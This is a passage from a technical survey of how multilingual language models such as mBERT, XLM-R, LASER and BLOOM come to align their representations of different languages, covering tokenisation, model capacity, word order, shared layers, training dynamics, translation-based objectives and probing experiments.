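In *Tomato, Tomato, Tomate*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept mBERT's tokenisation but grouped its subwords by the similarity of their vectors and gave each group a single vector. The groups contained synonyms, similar numbers and translations in different scripts. Some had errors, such as a group for "I" made up mostly of single letters. With one vector for every 20 subwords and some further training, the model kept over 90% of its performance on classification tasks.

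A model with 40% as many vectors as the original did as well or better in two of the tests of transfer from English, question answering and passage ranking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared meanings act as anchors. For these tests, they first used bilingual dictionaries to pull the vectors of translated words together, so the anchors did not come from monolingual training alone. They measured only task scores, not how similar the model's internal representations were.

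### Tokenisers adapted to each language

*LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cuts to each language without trying to align them across languages. A byte-pair tokeniser trained mostly on English may first join the "t" and "h" in the German word "Rathaus" ("town hall"), and it then cannot produce the word's two parts, "Rat" and "haus", even if both are in its vocabulary. *LangMAP* keeps the vocabulary fixed but estimates separate token probabilities for each language, then chooses the most probable way to cut each text.

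In Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, LangMAP found 12 to 21 percentage points more of the true boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, but this rarely helped the models. The team adapted two small autoregressive models to individual languages and tested their grammar in nine combinations of model and language. Only one combination improved reliably, with Hungarian rising from 95.3% to 96.4%. Adding 16,000 new subwords worked better, raising Finnish from 87.3% to 91.3%.

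In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) trained a separate tokeniser with 8,000 subwords for each of 21 languages. They merged the vocabularies so that identical strings shared one entry, and chose the tokeniser according to the language of the text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one with Llama 3's tokeniser in 18 of the 21 languages, without a notable drop in English scores. The gains were largest in languages with non-Latin scripts.

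These tests measure how well a model works in each language it has learned. Better tokenisers also encode text in fewer tokens, so a model sees more content in the same number of training tokens. MoTo's gains may not involve any sharing between languages. Altıntaş and Raffel leave open whether the shared subwords help or interfere.

### Other ways to cut the same sentence

If a model's representations depended only on meaning, it would treat "wine" the same whether the tokeniser kept it whole or cut it into w·ine. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested this in 27 languages by cutting text in random alternative ways without changing the text or each model's vocabulary. Average scores over six tasks fell by 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B, relative to the normal cuts. English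 scores were comparatively stable.

Random cuts usually produce more tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with alternative cuts that kept the number of tokens within 5% of normal. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters as well as their number.

Cosine similarity between each model's internal vectors also identified fewer translations when the cuts were unfamiliar. Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less than other languages, and Thai lost most. The models had seen almost only the normal cuts in training, so the experiment shows that their representations depend on familiar pieces, but not whether training on matched pieces would bring languages closer together.

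### Better tokenised or more alike?

A model's scores in a language may rise because it processes that language better, even if its representations of different languages remain as separate as before. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the number of tokens a vocabulary gives to a language affects performance on word-level tasks, apart from any effect of overlap. Higher scores with MoTo or LangMAP therefore don't show that representations have become more shared. Al Kautsar and Koto measured retrieval as well as scores, and both improved, but they made several changes at once, so the cause of either improvement is uncertain.

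The Bible experiments can partly separate the two explanations because they cover every combination of vocabulary sizes. The best English vocabulary size depended on the Greek size, which would not happen if only the quality of each language's own tokenisation mattered. Quality also mattered, since retrieval was poor when both vocabularies were small.

The Russian results on Wikipedia give a similar check. All three models used the same vocabulary size for Russian, and their English XNLI scores stayed within about 0.75 points of 74%. Only the English tokenisation changed. As it became more like the Russian tokenisation, Russian accuracy rose by 2.7 points, which better tokenisation of Russian cannot explain. The Greek comparison is harder to interpret, because the worst pair also split Greek nearly into characters.

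Von Rad and colleagues separate the explanations most directly. They measure transfer by comparing bilingual and monolingual models that use the same tokeniser, so the advantage of a tokeniser that simply suited the second language better would largely cancel out. After they controlled for model quality, most of the effect on similarity remained, as did half to two thirds of the effect on shared storage of facts.

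They also found that a model with more vocabulary for a language could answer factual questions correctly from earlier layers, which may be why translations became similar earlier. The objection therefore fails for similarity, although transfer did not rise with it. A tokeniser covering fewer languages probably cut both English and the second language into longer pieces, so the greater similarity may come from the longer pieces and not from a better match between the two languages.

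## How languages align without translations

mBERT and XLM-R give many translations similar vectors, although their monolingual objective only rewards predicting text in each language. A model could do that while representing every language separately. Shared tokens do not fully explain the similarity, since masked models can transfer well between languages that have no tokens in common.

### The capacity argument

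Wu and colleagues suggest an explanation that does not depend on shared tokens. Languages have similar structure, so a model that learned each one separately would learn much the same computations several times. A model that reuses one computation for all its languages can use the parameters it saves to predict text better. Reuse works only if the languages' vectors have the same layout, so training brings the vectors of translations together as a side effect.

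Suppose a model has to fill in the verb in "The cats ___ on the sofa" and "Los gatos ___ en el sofá". In both sentences it has to find the subject and recognise that it is plural. If "cats" and "gatos" have similar vectors, the model can use the same weights to do this in both languages; otherwise it needs a separate set for each.

Dufter and Schütze (2020) argue similarly in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, and predict that a model with far more parameters than its training text requires may represent its languages separately, because it does not need to save parameters.

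### Separately trained models

If languages have similar structure, models that each learn a single language should develop similar representations. Wu and colleagues trained separate BERTs on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese and looked for a rotation from one model's vectors to another's:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F$$

As in CKA, matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of a sentence and its translation. The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ allows $W$ to rotate or reflect the vectors but not to stretch them. A good fit therefore means that the two models' sentence vectors were already arranged in much the same way. Translated sentences (10,000 in this case) are needed only to find $W$, not to train the models.

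The rotation also let skills transfer from English to Chinese. Wu and colleagues took the lower layers of the English BERT, added new layers on top, and trained the new layers on name recognition or parsing in English. They then ran Chinese text through the lower layers of the Chinese BERT, rotated the vectors into the English model's space, and passed them to the new layers. This worked reasonably well, and best with vectors from the middle layers. A single model trained on both languages usually did better, especially on name recognition.

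The bilingual models' representations were only slightly more similar across languages, as measured by CKA, than those of the separate models. Much of the shared geometry therefore arises without joint training. Because CKA ignores rotation, the main contribution of joint training may be a common set of coordinates.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* extends the test to autoregressive models with 125 million parameters, each trained on up to a gigabyte of text in one of nine languages. After fitting a rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences, the researchers searched for each remaining sentence's translation among about a thousand candidates. They found it 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. With more flexible maps, including a small neural network, they found it about 81% of the time. English made up at most 0.1% of the other languages' text, too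 little to explain the results.

The same rotation transferred facts from one model to another. For example, the researchers could take the English model's vector for "Japan" in a prompt about Japan's capital, rotate it, and insert it into the German model in place of its vector for "Frankreich" in "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". In such tests, the German model gave the inserted country's capital a higher probability than before in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the inserted vector came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. Across five target languages, the rate with the rotation was 66% to 85%. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but it counts any rise in probability.

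These results support the first premise of the capacity argument, but they do not show that a jointly trained model will learn the rotation by itself. In Doshi and colleagues' small models, probes failed to transfer even though translations had similar geometry.

### Word order

K and colleagues tested how much of the useful similarity between languages comes from word order. While training models on Fake-English and a second language, they swapped a proportion of all token pairs in each sentence of both languages. They left the task data in normal order. The table shows scores in the second language.

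| Second language | XNLI, no swaps | 25% | 100% | Names, no swaps | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 70.9 | 68.9 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| Hindi | 59.6 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 62.9 | 24.8 | 2.9 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 63.6 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

Word order clearly helps, but XNLI accuracy stayed well above chance even after the heaviest shuffling, when the models could still learn which words occur together in a sentence. Some of the drop in accuracy may not be due to worse transfer, because shuffled text probably also makes a model worse at each language. K and colleagues do not report the Fake-English scores for these models that would separate the two effects.

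In another experiment, the researchers replaced the second language's text with random words drawn at their real frequencies. XNLI accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%, close to guessing. Word frequencies alone are therefore not enough to align the languages, though a model whose only Spanish text is random words has little chance of learning Spanish at all.

Dufter and Schütze trained small models on an easy-to-read English New Testament of 17,000 sentences and a Fake-English copy of it, made by adding 2,048 to every token's number. Their network has BERT's 12 layers, but its vectors have only 64 numbers and it has fewer than a million parameters. One model takes under 40 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, so they could train each version five times.

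They measured alignment with a multilinguality score:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}(\rho_0 + \rho_8 + \tau_0 + \tau_8)$$

$\rho_l$ is the accuracy of cosine retrieval for sentences using vectors from layer $l$, averaged over both retrieval directions, and $\tau_l$ is the same measure for single vocabulary entries. Layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer. The standard model scored 0.16 and 0.97 for sentences and 0.88 and 0.79 for vocabulary entries. The mean of the four scores, $\mu$, is 0.70.

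Dufter and Schütze then reversed every Fake-English sentence, so that "He ate wild honey." became the Fake-English equivalent of ". honey wild ate He". The score fell to 0.01, although the model predicted hidden tokens about as well as before. Reversal keeps the vocabulary and each word's frequency and neighbours, so the two languages were still almost identical in structure.

The proposed explanation for why reversing word order hinders alignment is BERT's use of position vectors. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position depends on the length of the sentence, so the model has no fixed correspondence between positions to learn. If this explanation is right, similar structure helps only where the architecture can exploit it, and an architecture that encodes the distance between words might cope better with reversal.

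The effect also appeared when Dufter and Schütze trained full-size BERTs on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi, with a separate vocabulary for each language. Reversing the German text lowered German XNLI accuracy from 57% to 41%, while Hindi accuracy stayed at about 45%. No natural language has the exact reverse of another's word order, so real differences in word order should lower accuracy less.

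### Sharing layers

Wu and colleagues tested whether alignment depends on sharing parameters by giving each language its own copy of the lower layers in their eight-layer masked models. Both copies fed into the same upper layers. The table shows XNLI accuracy after training on the task in English.

| Separate for each language | French | Russian | Chinese | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 | – |
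| Layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 3.4 |
| Layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 | 22.6 |
| Vocabulary vectors and layers 1–3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 7.8 |
| Vocabulary vectors and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 29.6 |

Giving each language its own copy of the lowest three layers did little harm, but doing so for six layers brought performance on Chinese close to chance. With five shared layers, the separate lower layers learned to produce compatible vectors for the layers above, even though nothing required this, but with only two shared layers they mostly did not.

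One weakness of the test is that Wu and colleagues froze the separate layers during task training and adjusted only the shared ones. The model with six separate layers therefore had only two that could adapt to the task, which would lower its performance in English too. But this limit applied equally to all three language pairs, and with layers 1–6 separate, Chinese lost 30.9 points while French lost 11.7, so much of the loss in Chinese must come from poorer transfer.

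The results are consistent with the capacity argument but don't prove it, because separate copies both give the model more parameters and remove the shared computation. Either change could reduce alignment.

### Depth and size

K and colleagues varied the number of layers in models of Fake-English and Russian, making the deeper models narrower to keep the parameter count nearly constant, at 133 to 139 million.

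| Layers | Fake-English | Russian | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |

The models improved in both languages as depth increased to six layers. From six to 24 layers, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points in Fake-English but by 4.5 in Russian, so the extra depth mainly improved transfer. K and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract better features of meaning and structure, which the languages share.

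K and colleagues found no sign that small models align their languages more than large ones, although the capacity argument seems to predict it. With 12 layers, the gap was 18.9 points at 4 million parameters, 15.2 at 30 million, 13.3 at 133 million and 14.2 at 283 million. The last two gaps are within the range they found when they changed only the number of attention heads. Among models of four languages, one with 16 layers and 15% of the usual parameters scored four points lower in English but slightly higher in Hindi, which again suggests that depth matters more than size.

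Holmström and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM, a family of autoregressive models covering 46 languages. Versions with at least 1.1 billion parameters developed strong sharing, while the 560-million-parameter version did not. Parameter count alone cannot explain this, because Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model shares strongly. Qwen3 was trained on about 100 times as much text as BLOOM, so each of its parameters had more to encode, which fits the capacity argument. Within the BLOOM family, however, the larger models share more even though they had less text to encode per parameter. Instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions, raised the small BLOOM model's interlingual local overlap from 0.25 to 0.37, so its size had not ruled out sharing.

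### When a model has room to spare

The best evidence for the capacity argument comes from Dufter and Schütze. They removed three links between the languages (shared position vectors, shared special markers and random replacement across languages) and enlarged the network to the dimensions of the standard BERT, with vectors of 768 numbers. They made these changes separately and together.

| Change | Multilinguality score, small network | Multilinguality score, full-size network |
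|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate special markers | 0.66 | not reported |
| No random replacement | 0.68 | not reported |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Size alone had a modest effect. Without the shared position vectors, however, the large network kept the languages entirely separate, while the small network still aligned them to some extent. The capacity argument predicts this, since a network with room to represent two languages separately can do so without learning a less obvious correspondence between them.

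Dufter and Schütze's scores only partly support their conclusion that all four elements (shared positions, shared markers, random replacement and limited size) are necessary. Removing the shared markers or random replacement alone changed the scores little, and most of the drop came from no longer sharing position vectors.

The full-size network was also extremely large for a text of 228,000 words. With all three links removed, it largely memorised the training text, predicting it almost perfectly but doing worse than the small standard model on text it had not seen. Dufter and Schütze note that a model trained on 104 Wikipedias is unlikely to have that much spare capacity.

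The main experiments used the same sentences in both languages, in effect a translated corpus, although the model never saw which sentences matched. When each language had a different half of the text, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. These models also fitted their training text less well, so some of the drop may come from having less data.

At full scale, Dufter and Schütze removed the three links together but did not vary the size of the network. XNLI accuracy fell from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi, while English stayed at about 75%. This conflicts with the result from Wu and colleagues, whose model without such links still scored 60.8% in Chinese. The results may differ because Dufter and Schütze stopped training before the languages aligned. They used at most a gigabyte of text per language and went through it twice.

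In one study, researchers sped up alignment without using translations. They trained simple word vectors for each language, aligned the vectors automatically, and replaced 30% of the tokens selected for prediction with similar words from another language. In small models, alignment appeared earlier in training. In full-size models, XNLI accuracy rose by 4 points in German and 9 in Hindi.

### Comparing monolingual objectives

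K and colleagues trained models with and without next-sentence prediction, a task mBERT learned alongside filling in missing tokens. Dropping it raised XNLI accuracy by 1.8 points in Spanish, 1.1 in Hindi and 1.0 in Russian, but by at most 0.8 in Fake-English, so the transfer gap narrowed by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Name recognition improved in Spanish and Russian and fell slightly in Hindi. Next-sentence prediction therefore seems to hurt transfer slightly, but not enough to explain much of mBERT's disadvantage against XLM-R, which does not use it.

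Masked and autoregressive training have so far been compared only indirectly. Separately trained models of both kinds develop representations that a rotation can align, so the difference in how they transfer between languages without shared tokens may arise during joint training.

### Alignment over the course of training

In Dufter and Schütze's small models, alignment appeared late, when predictions had almost stopped improving. In the full-size network, most of it came after the model had begun to overfit, or get worse on new text. When Dufter and Schütze also removed the three links, even much longer training produced no alignment.

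Researchers who track large autoregressive models through training mostly report that languages align early. The two findings are compatible, because a large model has already trained on billions of tokens by its first saved checkpoint.

The most detailed record comes from Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, without deliberately including translations, and saved 200 versions of it, one every 185 million tokens. They tested how well each version translated single words when given five examples.

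After 9.5 billion training tokens, the model could repeat a word correctly 94% of the time and recognised correct verb agreement in six European languages in over 90% of cases. It was still poor at translation, and at one stage 56% of its answers were wrongly copied words. When prompted for the French equivalent of German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), it copied the first token, "irr", and continued with "irréparable". It first learned to translate word pairs that share tokens, and began to translate words with no tokens in common correctly at about 11 billion tokens. By the end of training, it translated 32% of all the test words correctly.

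This timing may matter for the results without shared tokens, because Kallini and colleagues stopped training at 6.6 billion tokens, before the point at which Körner and colleagues' model in *Copy First, Translate Later* began to translate across unrelated spellings. But Kallini and colleagues' models were much smaller, and the similarity of their token vectors had already levelled off. Körner and colleagues' model also had shared tokens elsewhere in its vocabulary, which could have helped it.

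In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied 26 saved versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that covers mainly European languages. In one example, they averaged the model's vectors for "mill" over prompts in several language pairs and inserted the result into a prompt asking for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", the vector represents the concept in a form that works across languages.

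For most language pairs, even early in training, inserting the averaged vector produced the intended word at least as often as asking the model to translate that word directly. However, EuroLLM is weak evidence about monolingual objectives because its training data included translations. Its saved versions are also too far apart to show how alignment began, with one per 150 billion tokens on average over four trillion tokens of training.

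Several studies use versions of BLOOM saved during training. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the parts of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that handle verb agreement in different languages. These parts became more alike over training, abruptly for some language pairs and gradually for others. Holmström and colleagues report that sharing between languages in the 1.1-billion-parameter model jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They had only about six saved versions per model size, so a fast but gradual rise could look like a jump.

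In von Rad and colleagues' bilingual models, representations of English and the second language generally became more aligned over 30 billion tokens, most clearly for Arabic and Chinese, which do not share a script with English. Meanwhile, the benefit of English training for predicting the second language generally fell, levelling off after 8 to 10 billion tokens in that language. Compared with models trained on the second language alone, the bilingual models still predicted French better, but they predicted German about equally well and Arabic and Chinese worse.

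Models may also become more specialised by language after their representations begin to align. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that alignment emerged relatively early, while the number of neurons specific to one language fell quickly at first and then rose until the end of training.

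## Training objectives that use translations

Under a monolingual objective, translations get similar vectors only as a by-product of learning to predict text. With parallel text, training can directly reward the model for learning which sentences correspond. Common methods are filling gaps in a sentence and its translation together, translating through a shared encoder, and contrastive learning, which compares the vectors of whole sentences. These objectives require different information in the top layer, and some still require it to encode the language of the input.

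### Filling gaps in translated pairs

Lample and Conneau, who developed XLM, call their objective translation language modelling. For the pair "You can leave." and "Puedes irte.", it has four steps:

1. Join the two sentences into one input.
2. Restart the position numbers at the first Spanish token, so that "You" and "Puede" have the same position.
3. Hide random tokens in both sentences, which might give "You can ___. ___s irte."
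4. Predict each hidden token from the top-layer vector at its gap, as in ordinary masked training.

The English half alone fits "stay" or "swim" as well as "leave", but the Spanish "irte" rules out the first two. To use that clue, the model has to attend strongly to the Spanish tokens when it fills the English gap, and their vectors have to carry information in a form that helps it choose an English word. Training therefore encourages the layers below the top to represent the two languages in compatible ways.

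As in ordinary masked training, the top layer still needs some information about the language to choose between "leave" and "ir". The loss also does not compare the vectors of the two sentences.

Lample and Conneau's parallel text always paired English with another language, and included United Nations documents for Arabic and Chinese and film subtitles for Thai and Turkish. When they added training on these pairs to ordinary gap-filling, XNLI accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% in English and from 70.7% to 74.4% on average in the other 14 languages. English gained about half as much as the other languages, so the gap between them shrank from 12.5 to 10.6 points. Among those 14, French and Russian gained least, at 2.2 points each, and Vietnamese gained most, at 4.9. The two models have the same architecture, but the one that used translated pairs was also trained on extra text, which may account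 for some of the improvement.

### Translating through a shared encoder

LASER's encoder computes a vector for each token. It builds the sentence vector by taking the largest value of each coordinate across these token vectors, so two tokens with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2) would give (3, 4). A second network, the decoder, generates the translation from the sentence vector one token at a time. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to reduce the decoder's errors.

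The decoder receives the source sentence only through a single vector, so training favours a top encoder layer that captures the sentence's whole meaning. The encoder never has to produce words in the input language, and information about whether the input was Spanish or German helps little when the decoder is generating English.

However, the objective does not penalise the encoder for keeping this information. A decoder could learn to read Spanish sentences from one region of the vector space and German sentences from another. The reason to expect a common region is again the capacity argument, since learning one way of reading vectors takes fewer parameters than learning 93 ways.

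LASER gives the decoder a single sentence vector, but most translation systems give it the vectors of all the source tokens. The encoder then has less need to compress the sentence into its meaning, and details of wording and grammar can reach the decoder directly. Results for LASER may therefore not hold for other translation models.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains sentence vectors directly, without word prediction. It suits search across languages. *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) describes how many search systems compute document vectors in advance, convert each query into a vector separately and look for the document vectors closest to it. In these systems, an English query can find a Spanish document only if their vectors are close.

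Suppose a training batch contains $N$ English sentences with vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and their Spanish translations with vectors $y_1, \ldots, y_N$. A standard loss for sentence $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(x_i, y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(x_i, y_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct translation among the $N$ candidates. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the probabilities.

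The table shows invented cosines for a batch of three sentences, with a temperature of 0.1.

| English sentence | Puedes irte. | El gato duerme. | Está lloviendo. | Probability of correct translation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can leave. | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| The cat is sleeping. | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| It is raining. | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

For the first row, dividing the cosines by 0.1 gives 7, 5 and 4, and their exponentials are about 1,097, 148 and 55. The correct translation's share is 1,097 out of 1,300, or 0.84, so the row's loss is the negative logarithm of 0.84, which is 0.17. The average loss over the three rows is 0.51. Training usually also computes the loss from Spanish to English, which is 0.25 here, and averages the two.

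Most of the loss comes from the sentence about the cat, which is closer to "Está lloviendo" ("It is raining") than to its own translation. Training pushes each wrong candidate away in proportion to its probability, so for this sentence it pushes "Está lloviendo" away about 55 times as hard as "Puedes irte". The third row, with a loss of only 0.02, has little effect on any of the vectors.

The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so lowering every cosine in a row by 0.3 would not change it. The vectors can therefore still mark which language a sentence is in. Suppose each vector consists of a meaning part of length 1 and one extra coordinate, which is 1 for English and −1 for Spanish. If a sentence and its translation have the same meaning part, their cosine is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If the meaning parts of unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.2, an unrelated Spanish sentence scores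 (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4. The translation still scores higher, and with two unrelated Spanish candidates the loss is only 0.04.

The choice of candidates can change this. An unrelated English sentence would score (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and beat the correct translation. Adding two such sentences to the candidates raises the loss from 0.04 to 6.7, which strongly pushes the model to drop the marker. Contrastive learning therefore rewards translations for being closer to the query than other sentences, but it strongly pushes the top layer to discard the language only if the candidates include sentences in the same language as the query.

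### Probing four encoders for grammatical traits

If an encoder discards the input language, a probe should also struggle to recover that language's grammatical traits from the encoder's vectors. Choenni and Shutova tested this on LASER, XLM, mBERT and the 12-layer XLM-R. They chose 25 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of how languages differ. These include whether the verb comes before its object, and suppletion, in which forms of the same verb have unrelated stems, as in "go" and "went".

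The researchers took 10,000 sentences in each of 14 languages and labelled every sentence with its language's value for the feature, even if the sentence did not show it. A Spanish sentence without an adjective, for example, still got the label for languages that put adjectives after nouns. The probe was a small network with 100 hidden units, and the encoders stayed frozen.

A probe tested on its training languages could succeed just by recognising the language. The researchers therefore used seven pairs of related languages, training on the first of each pair and testing on the second:

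- Russian and Ukrainian
- Danish and Swedish
- Czech and Polish
- Portuguese and Spanish
- Hindi and Marathi
- Macedonian and Bulgarian
- Italian and French

The table shows top-layer F1 scores for seven of the features. The baseline comes from encoders with random weights, from which the probe learned only to give the most common answer.

| Feature | Baseline | LASER | XLM | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
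| Order of subject, object and verb | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Order of adjective and noun | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Definite articles | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Verb suppletion by tense and aspect | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Verb suppletion in commands | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Forms for commands and "let's" | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
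| Order of subject and verb | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

mBERT and XLM-R both scored higher than LASER and XLM on 22 of the 25 features. The averages over all the features are closer together, at 0.73 for LASER, 0.74 for XLM, 0.80 for mBERT and 0.81 for XLM-R. The largest differences are in features of verbs, while all four encoders scored close to 1 on basic word order. None of them did well on how languages form questions, even when the researchers used only questions as input.

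Choenni and Shutova then probed every layer. In LASER and XLM, the scores were highest in layers 1 and 2 and fell steadily from layer 3. In mBERT and XLM-R, they stayed stable throughout. In a further test, the probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights itself:

$$h = \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} s_l h_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the sentence vector from layer $l$, the weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\lambda$ scales the result. The probes relied almost entirely on the first layers of LASER and XLM, but spread the weights more evenly across the layers of mBERT and XLM-R.

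Two-dimensional maps of the sentence vectors showed a similar contrast. The languages started in separate regions in all four encoders. In LASER and XLM, they had merged by the last layers. In mBERT and XLM-R, they grouped by family in the middle layers and then began to separate again at about layer 10.

Choenni and Shutova speculate that the training objectives explain the contrast. On this account, training for translation does not reward an encoder for keeping the grammar of the source language, while training to fill gaps in translated pairs encourages a model to align the two languages. A model with a monolingual objective has to identify the language, or it might put a French word in a Spanish sentence.

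### Other explanations for the contrast

Verb suppletion shows the sharpest contrast, but the result depends on very few languages. The database lacked values for many languages, so the probe was trained on Russian, Czech and Macedonian and tested on Ukrainian, Polish and Bulgarian, all of which are Slavic. With LASER, it was right for 81% of the Ukrainian sentences, almost all of the Polish ones and 9% of the Bulgarian ones. With mBERT, the figures were 96%, 100% and 88%, so much of the difference comes from Bulgarian. Accuracy for a single language was often close to 0% or 100% on other features too, so one or two languages can determine a score.

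The encoders also differ in more than their objectives.

| Encoder | Layers | Parameters | Vocabulary | Languages | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 5, recurrent | 52 million | 50,000 | 93 | Translations |
| XLM | 12 | 250 million | 95,000 | 15 | Wikipedia and translations |
| mBERT | 12 | 172 million | 110,000 | 104 | Wikipedia |
| XLM-R | 12 | 270 million | 250,000 | 100 | Web text |

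The number of parameters does not distinguish LASER and XLM from the other two models. LASER and XLM do have smaller vocabularies and cover fewer languages, but neither difference is a likely cause of their lower scores, because XLM has the most vocabulary entries per language and LASER covers nearly as many languages as XLM-R. The two models could have lower scores for different reasons. LASER is much smaller than the others and has a different architecture. XLM was not trained on eight of the 14 languages, including five of the seven used to train the probes. Choenni and Shutova found that XLM did about as well as LASER on the three test languages it had not seen, and concluded that it generalises to new languages. But LASER's own scores were low, so this does not show how XLM would have done if it had been trained on those languages.

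Choenni and Shutova probed only the version of XLM trained with translated pairs. Lample and Conneau had also trained a version without them, and probing both would have been a cleaner test because the architecture and the languages would have stayed the same.

The proposed explanation also fits LASER better than it fits XLM. XLM's top layer has to predict words in the right language even when it fills in masked words in translated sentence pairs, and much of XLM's training used text in one language at a time.

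Even if cross-lingual training does cause encoders to lose grammatical information, that loss does not show that they have gained shared features. Probe scores for Bulgarian verb grammar might be low because an encoder represents all languages by their meaning, or because it represents Bulgarian poorly. The merged regions on the maps are better evidence for a common space, but these maps can distort distances and do not show whether translations are close together. Some grammatical information also remained, since probes still recovered basic word order almost perfectly from the top layers of LASER and XLM.

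In a follow-up, *Investigating Language Relationships in Multilingual Sentence Encoders*, Choenni and Shutova (2022) repeated the probes and added an experiment on mBERT and XLM-R. They subtracted the mean vector of one language, such as Spanish, from the vectors of all the others. Probes for a grammatical feature then tended to fail on languages with the same value as Spanish for that feature, but mostly kept their scores on languages with a different value. If each language encoded its grammar in its own way, removing the Spanish mean should have affected only Spanish. mBERT and XLM-R therefore appear to encode the same grammatical trait similarly in different languages, even though the languages occupy separate regions of the vector space.

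When Choenni and Shutova subtracted each language's mean from its vectors, their probes' accuracy fell to chance. For basic word order, it dropped from 100% to 57% in mBERT and 53% in XLM-R. Libovický and colleagues found that a classifier can still identify most languages after centring. The two results are compatible because Choenni and Shutova trained their probes on the original vectors and tested them on the altered ones, so the probes could not adapt.

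The 2022 experiment did not include LASER or XLM because the subtraction method was not designed for them, so it adds no evidence about whether the training objective caused the original contrast.

### Continuing training with translation

One way to isolate the effect of translation is to take a model trained with a monolingual objective and continue its training on translation. *Can Machine Translation Bridge Multilingual Pretraining and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning?* (Ji, Mickus and colleagues, 2024) compared four public models. The first, mBART, is an encoder-decoder trained to reconstruct damaged text in 50 languages. The other three are versions of mBART trained further on translation, either from 49 languages into English, from English into 49 languages, or between any two of the 50.

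The researchers kept only the encoders and trained them on eight tasks, usually in English. They then tested the encoders in other languages and averaged the scores across languages. The table shows four of the tasks and includes NLLB, a model trained for translation from the start.

| Model | XNLI | Recognising paraphrases | Names (F1) | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART | 67.6 | 89.2 | 77.7 | 72.7 |
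| mBART, then into English | 65.9 | 85.6 | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| mBART, then between any two languages | 60.2 | 87.2 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| mBART, then from English | 48.1 | 81.7 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| NLLB | 68.3 | 73.4 | 54.2 | 71.4 |

All three continued models scored below mBART on all eight tasks. Ji and colleagues concluded that explicit alignment of sentences harms cross-lingual transfer.

The largest drop may simply be due to forgetting, because the encoder of a model that translates only from English never reads the other languages. The version that translates into English is a fairer test because its encoder reads many languages. It lost only 1.7 points on XNLI but 16.2 on names. NLLB also did well on XNLI and badly on names. Translation may therefore preserve the meaning of whole sentences better than the details needed to label individual words.

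The comparison does not include a version of mBART that was trained further on a monolingual objective for as long, so it cannot separate the effect of translation from the effect of further training. Ji and colleagues also warn that the models were not all trained on the same data.

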